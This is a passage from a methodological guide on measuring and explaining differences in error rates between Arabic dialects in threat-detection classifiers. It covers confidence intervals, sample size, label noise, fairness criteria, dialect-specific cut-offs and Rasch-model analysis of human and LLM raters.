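The intervals overlap between 1.7% and 2.5%, but the rates may still differ. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals can overlap even when a test of the difference is significant at the 5% level. Checking for overlap compares the top of the Egyptian interval with the bottom of the Moroccan one, as if both samples were far off in opposite directions, which is much less likely than one being far off. The standard errors, which measure the typical sampling error, are 0.50 percentage points for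 Egyptian and 0.85 for Moroccan. The standard error of the difference is √(0.50² + 0.85²) = 0.99 percentage points, not 0.50 + 0.85 = 1.35.

The evaluator should therefore calculate an interval for the difference. The usual formula gives 2 ± 1.96 × 0.99, or 0.1 to 3.9 points, which just excludes zero. Newcombe's method, which builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals, suits small counts better and gives an interval from just below zero to 4.3 points. The ratio of the two rates is even less certain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9. So the test suggests that the system flags harmless Moroccan texts more often, but the true gap could be negligible or twice as large as the measured one.

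Whether a gap differs from zero may also not matter much, since a large enough sample will make even a trivial gap statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a limit chosen in advance. With a limit of one point, the example is inconclusive because its interval, 0.0 to 4.3, includes values above and below the limit. The whole interval would have to be above one point to show that the system exceeds the limit, or below one point to show that it stays within it. The right limit depends on what happens to a text after it is flagged.

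### How many texts the test needs

The evaluator can calculate the sample size before collecting any texts. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a test at the 5% level, the number of texts needed in each variety is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For error rates of 1% and 3%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so *n* is about 770. With 400 texts per variety, the test would detect this gap only about half the time.

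| True rates | Texts needed in each variety |
|---|---|
| False positives, 1% and 2% | 2,320 harmless texts |
| False positives, 1% and 3% | 770 harmless texts |
| False positives, 1% and 5% | 280 harmless texts |
| False negatives, 10% and 15% | 680 threats |
| False negatives, 10% and 20% | 200 threats |

It is easy to find harmless texts in a dialect but hard to find 200 threats. Many evaluations will therefore measure the gap in false positives well but the gap in misses poorly. Evaluators should report this limitation and not treat the lack of a significant gap in misses as evidence that people are equally protected from threats in both varieties.

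These formulas count every text equally. For a weighted sample, the evaluator should replace *n* with the effective sample size, which can be much smaller.

### Paired texts

If the test contains the same messages in two varieties, the evaluator can compare the system's answers pair by pair. For example, if the 400 Egyptian texts and the 400 Moroccan texts are versions of the same messages, only the pairs in which the system flags one version but not the other contribute to the gap.

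| | Flagged only in Moroccan | Flagged only in Egyptian | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 Egyptian errors are also errors in Moroccan | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| The 4 Egyptian errors are on other messages | 12 | 4 | 7.7% |

The totals are 12 and 4 in both rows, but the first row is much stronger evidence of a gap. The probabilities come from an exact test that treats each changed answer as a coin toss. With five or fewer changed answers, the result can't be significant at the 5% level, even if every change goes in the same direction.

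In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. Pairing reduces uncertainty when the same items tend to be hard in both conditions, which is likely for two versions of one message.

### Several texts from one author or conversation

If the 12 wrongly flagged Moroccan texts came from three people who all use the same idiom, they would be weaker evidence than errors on texts by 12 different people. A rough correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of texts per author and *r* is the correlation between the system's errors on texts by the same author. With five texts per author and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 400 texts provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. The evaluator would then need about 1,700 texts per variety, instead of 770, to detect a difference between error rates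 of 1% and 3%.

Corrections on real tests can be larger. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related items. The clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages.

Translations of the same text form a cluster, so they make an overall average less certain than the same number of unrelated texts would. They make a comparison between varieties more certain, however, if the evaluator pairs the versions of each text. Repeated runs of the model on the same text also form a cluster, so the evaluator should average those runs first and then count the text once.

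Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated their intervals by resampling individual comments 2,000 times. The comments came from only 68 videos, and those under one video often share a topic, so the intervals may be too narrow. Resampling whole videos would have accounted for this, although Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clusters (groups of related items) is also unreliable in small tests. They suggest a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

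### Many comparisons at once

The test grid has 19 cells, one English and 18 Arabic, so comparing each Arabic cell with English on both error rates takes 36 tests. Even if no real gaps existed, about two of the 36 would be significant at the 5% level. Reporting only the largest gap makes this worse, because the largest of many noisy gaps is usually an overestimate.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those the user might not want to report.

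- **Holm's method** limits the chance of even one false finding. With 36 tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails.
- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.05/36, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it.

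*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for running 165 tests, which compared five dialects with Modern Standard Arabic across 11 kinds of harm. The study measured how often chatbots gave unsafe replies, not how well models label threats, but both kinds of comparison need a correction when there are many tests. Without one, about eight of the 165 tests would be significant by chance.

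Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for cells to examine more closely. Holm's method is better when each finding could lead to an accusation that the system is biased. Neither method can make up for having too few texts. Even if eight answers changed in one direction and none in the other, the result would fail Holm's first step among 36 tests. The evaluator should therefore name one or two main comparisons in advance, collect enough texts for those, and treat the rest as exploratory.

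### What the gap means when threats are rare

A gap of two percentage points can matter a great deal when a system screens real messages. For example, a system might screen a million posts in each dialect, including 1,000 threats per dialect, and detect 90% of the threats in both.

| | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Threats flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
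| Precision | 8.3% | 2.9% |

Moderators would read about 11 harmless posts for every real threat among the flagged Egyptian posts, and about 33 among the Moroccan ones. If nobody reviewed the flags, the system would wrongly penalise almost 20,000 more Moroccan posts than Egyptian ones.

Misses affect precision much less. If the system detected only 80% of Egyptian threats, precision would fall from 8.3% to 7.4%, but another 100 threats would go unnoticed. Precision doesn't measure that harm, so the false negative rate has to appear beside it.

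### Wrong reference labels can create or hide a gap

So far the calculations have assumed that the reference labels are correct. Suppose 1,000 Moroccan texts contain 50 threats and the annotators miss 10 of them. A perfect model flags all 50 threats, but 10 of those count as false positives because the annotators labeled them non-threats. With 960 texts labeled as non-threats, the model's apparent false positive rate is 10/960, or 1.0%. If the Egyptian annotators miss nothing, the same model has an apparent rate of 0% on the Egyptian texts, and the evaluator would report a gap caused entirely by annotation errors.

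Mistakes in the other direction distort the false negative rate even more. If annotators wrongly mark 10 of the 950 harmless texts as threats, a perfect model will appear to miss 10 of 60 threats, or 17%.

Label errors can also hide a real gap. If the model and the annotators miss the same 10 of 50 threats, the model's true false negative rate is 20% but its measured rate is zero. This is a serious risk with veiled threats, which both people and models can overlook. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves more generally that when annotators err more in one group, a classifier can have equal error rates across groups when measured against the flawed labels but unequal rates when measured against the correct ones.

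Fogliato and colleagues calculated how far the true error rates could be from the apparent ones if the only label errors are missed positives. Suppose the Moroccan data has 40 labelled threats, of which the system misses 4, and 960 labelled non-threats, of which it flags 20. If the annotators missed 10 threats, the true rates depend on how many of those 10 the system flagged.

| | Apparent rate | True rate if the system flagged all 10 | True rate if it flagged none |
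|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 8% | 28% |

The true Moroccan miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 28%, although the apparent rate is 10%. An Egyptian miss rate of 15% could be higher or lower than that true rate.

The researchers applied this method to COMPAS. Evaluations of COMPAS count a new arrest as reoffending, although many offences never lead to an arrest. The researchers asked what would happen if white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants but had escaped arrest more often. Under most assumptions about who escaped arrest, the disparities between the groups were larger than those published.

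In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 30% of test labels at random and measured how the results changed for the largest and smallest groups in each dataset. The smallest group's results changed more in every dataset. Real annotators don't err at random, but the finding suggests checking labels most carefully in the language or dialect with the fewest texts.

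### Correcting the labels with an expert sample

Relabelling every text is often too expensive, so the evaluator can have experts relabel a random sample from each combination of system answer and original label. The example below applies this method to the perfect model and the annotators who missed 10 threats.

| System's answer | Original label | Texts | Relabelled | Threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
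| Threat | Threat | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Threat | Not a threat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Not a threat | Not a threat | 950 | 200 | 0 |

The experts find that all 10 apparent false positives were real threats, so the false gap disappears. But if they had checked only those 10 disagreements, they could not have found a threat that both the system and the annotators missed.

Even with the sample of 200, the estimate is quite uncertain. The Wilson interval for 0 of 200 has an upper limit of 1.9%. At that rate, the 950 texts would contain about 18 threats, and the system would have missed 18 of 68 threats, or 26%. Having experts label more of the 950 texts would improve the estimate most.

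If the evaluator only needs to know how common threats are, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

Here *θ* is the true share of threats and *p* is the share of texts that the original labels mark as threats. The expert sample provides *q*₁, the share of real threats that the labels mark correctly, and *q*₀, the share of non-threats that they mark correctly. In the example, *p* is 0.04, *q*₁ is 0.8 and *q*₀ is 1, so *θ* is 0.04/0.8 = 5%, the correct figure. The formula also works if an LLM wrote the original labels. The evaluator can correct the error rates too by applying the formula separately to flagged and unflagged texts, provided they measure *q*₁ and *q*₀ in each group.

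When threats are rare, a small error in *q*₀ can ruin the estimate. If the expert sample gave a *q*₀ of 0.95 when the true value is 1, the estimate would be (0.04 − 0.05)/0.75, or −1.3%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had this problem on a set of film recommendations, where it estimated *q*₀ from three labels and three of the four corrected values were negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore adds an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in *q*₁ and *q*₀.

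The corrections depend on several assumptions:

- **The experts are right.** This is doubtful for contested texts, which need separate results here too.
- **The experts judge independently.** They should not see the system's answer or the original label, either of which could influence them.
- **The sample is random.** If experts choose the texts that look interesting, their findings don't apply to the rest.
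- **Each variety has its own sample.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that sharing one correction between models can bias a comparison or even reverse its direction when the judge's error rates differ. The same applies to varieties. If Moroccan annotators catch 80% of threats and Egyptian ones catch all of them, a shared figure of 90% overcorrects the Egyptian results and undercorrects the Moroccan ones.

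### Equal error rates, equal precision and calibration

Even with perfect labels and unlimited texts, people can disagree about which rates should be equal. The dispute over COMPAS involved three criteria, which apply to threat detection as follows.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in every variety |
| Equal precision | A flagged text is equally likely to be a threat in every variety |
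| Calibration | Texts that score 0.6 are threats 60% of the time in every variety, and likewise for other scores |

Journalists at ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its error rates differed by race. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated and had equal precision. Chouldechova showed that both descriptions were correct, and that they had to be, given how often each group reoffended in the data. She used this equation, in which *p* is prevalence:

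FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 39% of white defendants and 51% of black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, precision was 0.591 and the false negative rate was 0.48, which gives a false positive rate of 23%. With the same precision and false negative rate, the equation gives 37% for black defendants.

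The same conflict arises with threats. Suppose 0.1% of Egyptian posts and 0.3% of Moroccan posts are threats, and the system detects 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts in both dialects. The error rates are equal, but precision is 8.3% for Egyptian and 21% for Moroccan. To lower Moroccan precision to 8.3% with the same detection rate, the system would have to flag 3% of harmless Moroccan posts. People who write harmless posts in Moroccan would then be three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those who write them in Egyptian, because other people write more threats in Moroccan.

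Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that calibration and two "balance" conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or threats are equally prevalent in each group. The balance conditions require the average score for threats to be the same in each group, and the average score for non-threats to be the same in each group.

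A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of threats and *y* the average score of non-threats. In a calibrated system, the average score of all texts in a variety equals the prevalence *p*, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both varieties, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when *p* is approximately equal in both varieties or prediction is approximately perfect.

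When threats are rare in both varieties, the second case approximately holds. With prevalences of 0.1% and 0.3% and an average score of 0.5 for threats, the average scores of harmless posts would be 0.0005 and 0.0015. The difference is tiny, although the second score is three times the first. Precision can still differ greatly, as in the example above.

Each criterion protects against a different harm. Equal error rates protect people who write harmless messages and people who receive threats, because neither group's risk of a misclassified message depends on the dialect. Equal precision helps reviewers, who see only flagged posts and may start to dismiss Moroccan flags if most are false. Calibration matters when someone acts on the score itself. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of a threat in Egyptian and 20% in Moroccan, a police officer who treats the two scores alike will wrongly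 suspect more Moroccans.

Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A system that scores every post with the prevalence of threats in its dialect is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish threats from other posts. Equal precision is also a poor main goal, because it can require more false accusations in one dialect. The gap in error rates is therefore the best main measure of disparity, but evaluators should also report precision at the expected prevalence and check calibration wherever people see the scores.

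### Separate cut-offs for each dialect

An operator can try to equalise error rates by giving each dialect its own cut-off. Chouldechova suggests this option for risk scores and accepts that precision will then be unequal. In this invented example, the operator raises the Moroccan cut-off until the false positive rates match.

| | Cut-off | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
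| Egyptian | 0.5 | 1% | 10% |
| Moroccan, before | 0.5 | 3% | 10% |
| Moroccan, after | 0.7 | 1% | 22% |

In a million Moroccan posts with 1,000 threats, the change prevents almost 20,000 false positives but causes the system to miss another 120 threats. It removes the gap in false positive rates but creates one in miss rates. If the system ranks Moroccan texts less accurately than Egyptian ones, moving the cut-off can usually equalise only one of the two rates, and only a better model can improve both.

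The main objection to separate cut-offs is that they treat equal scores differently. The operator would flag an Egyptian post that scores 0.6 but not a Moroccan post with the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that calibration justifies treating people with the same score alike, since the score then corresponds to the same probability in each group. If the scores are calibrated, the objection is strong, because the operator would ignore some Moroccan posts that are just as likely to be threats as the Egyptian posts it flags.

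If the scores aren't calibrated, the objection is much weaker. Suppose the system gives Moroccan posts scores that are 0.2 too high because it misreads ordinary dialect words. A Moroccan post at 0.7 is then as likely to be a threat as an Egyptian post at 0.5, and a single cut-off would treat equally dangerous posts differently. The evaluator should therefore check calibration in each dialect before recommending separate cut-offs. Correcting the scores is better than using separate cut-offs, because reviewers will then see scores that mean the same thing in both dialects.

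Separate cut-offs also require the system to identify the dialect. Many short posts are valid in several dialects, and others mix them, so some posts would get the wrong cut-off. People who learned which dialect had the more lenient cut-off could add a few of its words to a threat.

The operator needs enough labelled texts to choose each cut-off. With only 400 harmless texts in a dialect, a cut-off that appears to give a false positive rate of 1% could really give 2.5%. The evaluator should also measure the remaining gap on texts that the operator did not use to choose the cut-offs.

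## Finding out why the error rates differ

An evaluator needs to know what caused a gap in error rates before recommending a fix. Raising the Moroccan cut-off helps if a system scores all Moroccan posts too high. It won't help much if the system misunderstands the posts, and it may do harm if the gap came from the annotators.

### Five explanations for one gap

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of harmless Moroccan texts and 4% of harmless Egyptian ones. At least five explanations are possible, and several may be true at once.

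| Explanation | What may have happened | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts | The Moroccan sample contains more borderline messages | The gap shrinks when the evaluator compares texts of the same kind |
| Different annotators | The Moroccan annotators call fewer texts threats, so more of the system's flags count as errors | The gap shrinks when the same people label both sets |
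| Different rater threshold | The system flags Moroccan texts on weaker evidence | It makes more false positives in Moroccan but misses fewer threats |
| Poor comprehension | The system misreads Moroccan words | It makes more of both errors and gets simple questions about the messages wrong |
| Different meaning of the label | "Threat" includes curses for one group of annotators, or for the system | Errors fall mostly on curses, although everyone understands the words |

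A difference in scores between dialects may partly reflect how strict the graders were. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026), a study by the data company Perle AI, native speakers graded LLMs' answers to 70 Egyptian and 33 Iraqi prompts. The models scored much better on the Egyptian prompts, but the Egyptian graders were also more lenient. Only one person graded each answer, and the researchers concluded that they could not attribute the gap to the models' knowledge alone.

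Even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates when the groups' data differ, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If two dialects differ only in how common threats are, a system given only the text will still have equal error rates. But if Moroccans express more of their threats as hints, even an ideal system may miss more of their threats.

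Pfohl and colleagues also warn that comparisons can be invalid when researchers select the data with a method that favours some cases over others, such as a keyword search. Adjusting the results afterwards is safe only if the evaluator knows how the selection worked.

### Telling a different threshold from poor comprehension

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory that help to separate these explanations:

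*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of threats that the system flags and *F* is its false positive rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the system separates threats from non-threats. The criterion, *c*, measures its threshold, and a negative value means that it flags readily. These rates are invented:

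| | False positive rate | False negative rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Moroccan, if only the threshold is lower | 21% | 4% | 2.56 | −0.47 |
| Moroccan, if only comprehension is worse | 25% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

A higher cut-off could restore the Egyptian error rates if only the threshold is lower, but not if comprehension is worse.

The error rates estimated earlier for MARBERTv2, the classifier of unsafe prompts, give a *d′* of about 2.3 on Moroccan and 3.8 on MSA. Its *c* is close to zero on both, so a difference in threshold probably doesn't explain the gap in *d′*. Poor comprehension of Moroccan might explain it, but harder texts or wrong reference labels would also lower *d′*.

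Zaghouani and colleagues added a dialect tag to prompts, which mostly changed Llama 3.1's threshold. Based on the estimated rates, the threshold (*c*) fell from −0.42 to −0.83, while sensitivity (*d′*) fell only from 1.4 to 1.3.

Other information in a prompt can move the threshold too. *Represented but misread* (2026) had LLMs judge whether texts were written by AI, after telling them that either 20% or 80% were. Saying 80% instead of 20% moved *c* by 1.19 on average and *d′* by only 0.14. In 24 of the 72 comparisons *c* did not move, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text. A measured threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a prompt that says threats are common in Moroccan posts could create a gap by itself.

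To test comprehension directly, the evaluator can ask the system who would act, what they would do, and to whom, without asking for a threat label. If the system answers correctly for a Moroccan message but still mislabels it, the error has a cause other than failing to understand the words.

A wrong answer about a message needs to be compared with the answer for the same message in another variety, because the message may be confusing in any variety. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) gave LLMs the same exam questions in two varieties of Egyptian Arabic, and almost all the models scored lower in the less prestigious one. Because a model can also fail an exam question when it lacks knowledge of the subject, the study separately counted how often each model got a question wrong in the less prestigious variety after answering it correctly in the other. A threat test can do the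 same with messages that the system interpreted correctly in MSA.

A system may understand a message and still label it differently from the annotators. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that LLMs often had difficulty distinguishing closely related moderation rules when the difference depended on intent, actionability or violent escalation. Zaghouani and colleagues attribute some of MARBERTv2's errors to the overlap between threatening, violent and insulting language. A system that mislabels insults as threats will have a higher false positive rate in whichever dialect's sample contains more insults, so the evaluator should calculate error rates separately for each kind of text.

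### Adjusting for the mix of texts

Composition adjustment estimates how much of the gap in error rates comes from the two dialects having different mixes of texts. The estimate is the gap that would remain if, for each kind of text, the system had the same error rate in both dialects.

In this invented example, each dialect has 1,000 non-threats, some of them contested.

| | Moroccan | Egyptian | Both |
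|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous non-threats | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 42 (7%) | 28 (3.5%) | 70 (5%) |
| Contested non-threats | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 (45%) | 60 (30%) | 240 (40%) |
| Observed false positive rate | 22.2% | 8.8% | |

The common error rates are 5% on unanimous texts and 40% on contested ones. Applying them to each dialect's mix gives the expected rates:

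Moroccan: (600 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 19%

Egyptian: (800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 12%

The observed gap is 13.4 percentage points, of which 7 are expected from the larger share of contested texts in the Moroccan sample. The other 6.4 points arose because the system made more errors on Moroccan texts at the same level of agreement.

The split depends on whose error rates the evaluator applies. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general formula that uses one group's rates as the baseline. For two dialects it becomes:

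gap = Σ (*m* − *e*) × *r*ₑ + Σ *m* × (*r*ₘ − *r*ₑ)

The sums run over the kinds of text. For each kind, *m* and *e* are its shares of the Moroccan and Egyptian samples, and *r*ₘ and *r*ₑ are the system's error rates on it in those samples. The mix explains 5.3 of the 13.4 points with Egyptian rates as the baseline and 7.6 with Moroccan rates. Economists have the same choice when they use the Oaxaca–Blinder method to break down pay gaps between groups, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes as a similar technique. The evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing the results.

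The same calculation works for topic, script, or whether the threat is explicit or implicit. However, it can adjust only for differences the evaluator has recorded, and each group needs enough texts to give a stable error rate.

### The unexplained gap on Egyptian Arabic

Bazaid and Zubiaga used composition adjustment to investigate why most models did worst on the Egyptian part of their sexism dataset, MuDAS. The Egyptian test set had the smallest shares of sexist comments (34.4%) and contested comments (24.9%). They grouped the comments into four levels by how many of the three annotators had called them sexist. They then calculated each model's error rate at each level across all dialects and applied these rates to each dialect's mix of levels.

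The gap is the Egyptian Macro-F1 minus the average of the Saudi and Moroccan scores. Based on the mix of comments, the expected gaps were between −0.027 and +0.009, depending on the model. The observed gaps were −0.073 for GPT-5.6 Terra with examples and −0.092 to −0.166 for the four Arabic LLMs, so the mix explains little of the gaps. These models misclassified Egyptian comments more often than Saudi and Moroccan comments with the same number of votes.

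Dialectness didn't explain much either. The Egyptian comments were the most dialectal, with an average ALDi score of 0.747, compared with 0.600 for Moroccan and 0.485 for Saudi. Bazaid and Zubiaga divided each dialect's comments into four groups by ALDi score. Every model had its highest error rate in the most dialectal group, but the increase from the least dialectal group was statistically clear only for two Arabic LLMs, ALLaM (12.5 percentage points) and Fanar (19.1). For GPT-5.6 Terra, the increase was 0.7 points. It also scored higher on the Moroccan comments than on the Saudi ones, which were less dialectal.

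The annotators remain a possible cause, because a different group labeled each dialect. The Egyptian annotators called the fewest comments sexist, which could mean that the comments were milder or that the annotators had a higher threshold for calling something sexist.

Composition adjustment can't rule out higher thresholds, because annotators' thresholds affect their votes. Suppose a mildly sexist comment would get one vote from the Saudi group and none from the Egyptian group. If an Egyptian wrote it, the adjustment would treat it like the Saudi comments that nobody considered sexist. A model that flagged it would then seem to do worse on Egyptian, even if it judged comments in both dialects the same way.

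The models' agreement with individual annotators somewhat supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 73% of the time with one Moroccan annotator, who called 35% of the test comments sexist, and 83–85% of the time with the other two, who called 53–54% sexist. One would expect this pattern if the model flags comments readily and the annotators have different thresholds. It doesn't show that the three Egyptian annotators had unusually high thresholds. Only having different groups label the same comments can settle that.

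### Separating texts, questions and raters

When different groups do label some of the same texts, the many-facet Rasch model can estimate how strong the texts are and how readily each person or model applies a label. It works with several graded questions about each text, which researchers call items. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "partly" and "yes", the model calculates the odds that a rater chooses the stronger one:

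log odds = text score − item difficulty − rater threshold − step threshold

- **Text score** is how strongly the text shows the quality being measured, here an intention to harm.
- **Item difficulty** is how strong a text must be for raters to agree with a particular question. "Is this hostile?" is easier to agree with than "Does the writer say they will injure someone?"
- **Rater threshold** is how strong a text must be before this rater gives the stronger answer.
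- **Step threshold** is how hard it is to move from one answer to the next, for example from "partly" to "yes".

Suppose a message has a text score of 1.5 and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. The possible answers are "no", "partly" and "yes", with step thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5. For a rater with a threshold of 0, the log odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 for "partly" over "no", and 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "yes" over "partly". Converting these to probabilities gives the first row of the table.

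| Rater threshold | "No" | "Partly" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| −0.7 | 3% | 23% | 75% |

Both rows have the same message and question. Lowering the rater threshold by 0.7 roughly doubles the odds at each step (*e*⁰·⁷ ≈ 2) and raises the chance of "yes" from 57% to 75%.

### Nine LLMs compared with human raters

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments. The ten rating questions range from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the scale, reports a reliability of 94% for both the comment scores and the annotators' thresholds, so the differences between annotators were consistent enough to measure.

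Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated the comment scores and question difficulties from the human ratings. They then held these fixed and used nine LLMs' ratings of 70 comments to estimate each model's threshold. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine had lower thresholds than the median person, so they rated comments as hateful more readily. The thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3, so Llama had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds.

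The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally less ready than their overall thresholds predicted to say that it called for violence or genocide or dehumanised its target. For example, about 88% of both people and LLMs considered one comment about violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of the people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of the LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the LLMs read the severe questions more literally.

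A single overall threshold could therefore mislead an evaluator about threats, because a model might label too many comments hateful and still too rarely recognise violence. Even the violence question is an imperfect measure of threat judgements, because it is about calls for violence, which are closer to incitement than to threats.

The thresholds also varied with the group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments to estimate a separate adjustment for each combination of model and target group, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most had higher ones for comments about gay people. Reversing the question order raised most models' thresholds, but the effect was clear only for the four least capable models.

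This is an English-language study, so it provides no evidence about how thresholds differ between languages or dialects. But its method for target groups could also be used for dialects.

### Adding a term for dialect

An evaluator could replace the target group with the dialect of the text:

log odds = text score − item difficulty − rater threshold − step threshold − dialect adjustment

Each system gets its own dialect adjustments, with Egyptian set to zero as the baseline. A Moroccan adjustment of −0.7 would mean that the system's odds of choosing the stronger answer are twice as high for a Moroccan text as for an equally strong Egyptian one.

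The model can't estimate this adjustment if Moroccans label only Moroccan texts and Egyptians label only Egyptian ones. Suppose it estimates −0.7, but every Moroccan text is really 0.7 stronger than estimated and every Moroccan annotator's threshold is 0.7 higher. The annotators would give the same labels because these two changes cancel, and the system would give the same answers if its true adjustment were 0. The data fit both accounts equally well, but the system is biased in only one of them. MuDAS has the same problem.

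Linking texts, which both groups of annotators label, can solve it. They put the two groups' thresholds on one scale, and there are several possible sources:

- **Shared texts.** These are in MSA or valid in both dialects, without words such as *'afiya*.
- **Texts in one dialect.** Both groups label a random selection of each other's texts, as in the labelling protocol.
- **Raters who know both dialects well.** They can label texts in each, although such people may not be typical of either community.

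Translating a message is not enough if each group labels only its own version. The evaluator then has to assume that both versions are equally threatening, which is one of the things the test should check.

Linking texts also require each annotator to have the same threshold in both dialects, which may not be true. An annotator might, for example, excuse rough language more easily in their own dialect. The evaluator can check by estimating the thresholds twice, once from shared texts and once from texts in a single dialect. If the two estimates differ, the annotators' thresholds need to be adjusted for dialect too.

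Each of the 70 comments that Sachdeva and Boudol used had more than 200 human ratings. With five annotators per dialect, each linking text would provide much less information, so a threat test would need many more of them. The evaluator would also have to write a set of graded questions about threats and try them out with annotators first.

### Finding the texts that cause the gap

A dialect adjustment describes a shift across all texts, but a few expressions may cause most of a gap. Differential item functioning means that an item is harder or easier for one group than for another after accounting for the overall difference between the groups. In a threat test, each item would be one message with a version in each dialect. If a system does slightly worse on Moroccan in general but fails completely on messages containing *'afiya*, those messages show differential item functioning.

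This is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. Sühr and colleagues explain that such a failure means either the test is flawed or the quality it measures differs between the groups.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such items in two translated tests. They gave 250 maths problems in 11 languages to 102 language models, and 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages to 103. For each language, they fitted a simpler Rasch model:

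P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model answers correctly half the time when the two are equal.

Item difficulties can't be compared directly across languages, because each language has its own scale. Dhar and colleagues aligned the scales using anchor items, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether each of the other items was harder or easier than in English, and corrected for the large number of tests.

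| | Maths problems | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Items that shifted significantly from English, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. Swahili had the highest share of shifted items in general knowledge and tied with Telugu for the highest in maths.

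The results show that translating a test can change individual items a great deal, even after accounting for how hard a language is overall. They don't show how often this happens with threats. The study didn't include Arabic or models with more than 20 billion parameters, and its questions had correct answers that didn't depend on annotators. The anchors' difficulty may also have shifted between languages, since Dhar and colleagues chose them for their stable rankings, without independent evidence that they were equally hard in every language.

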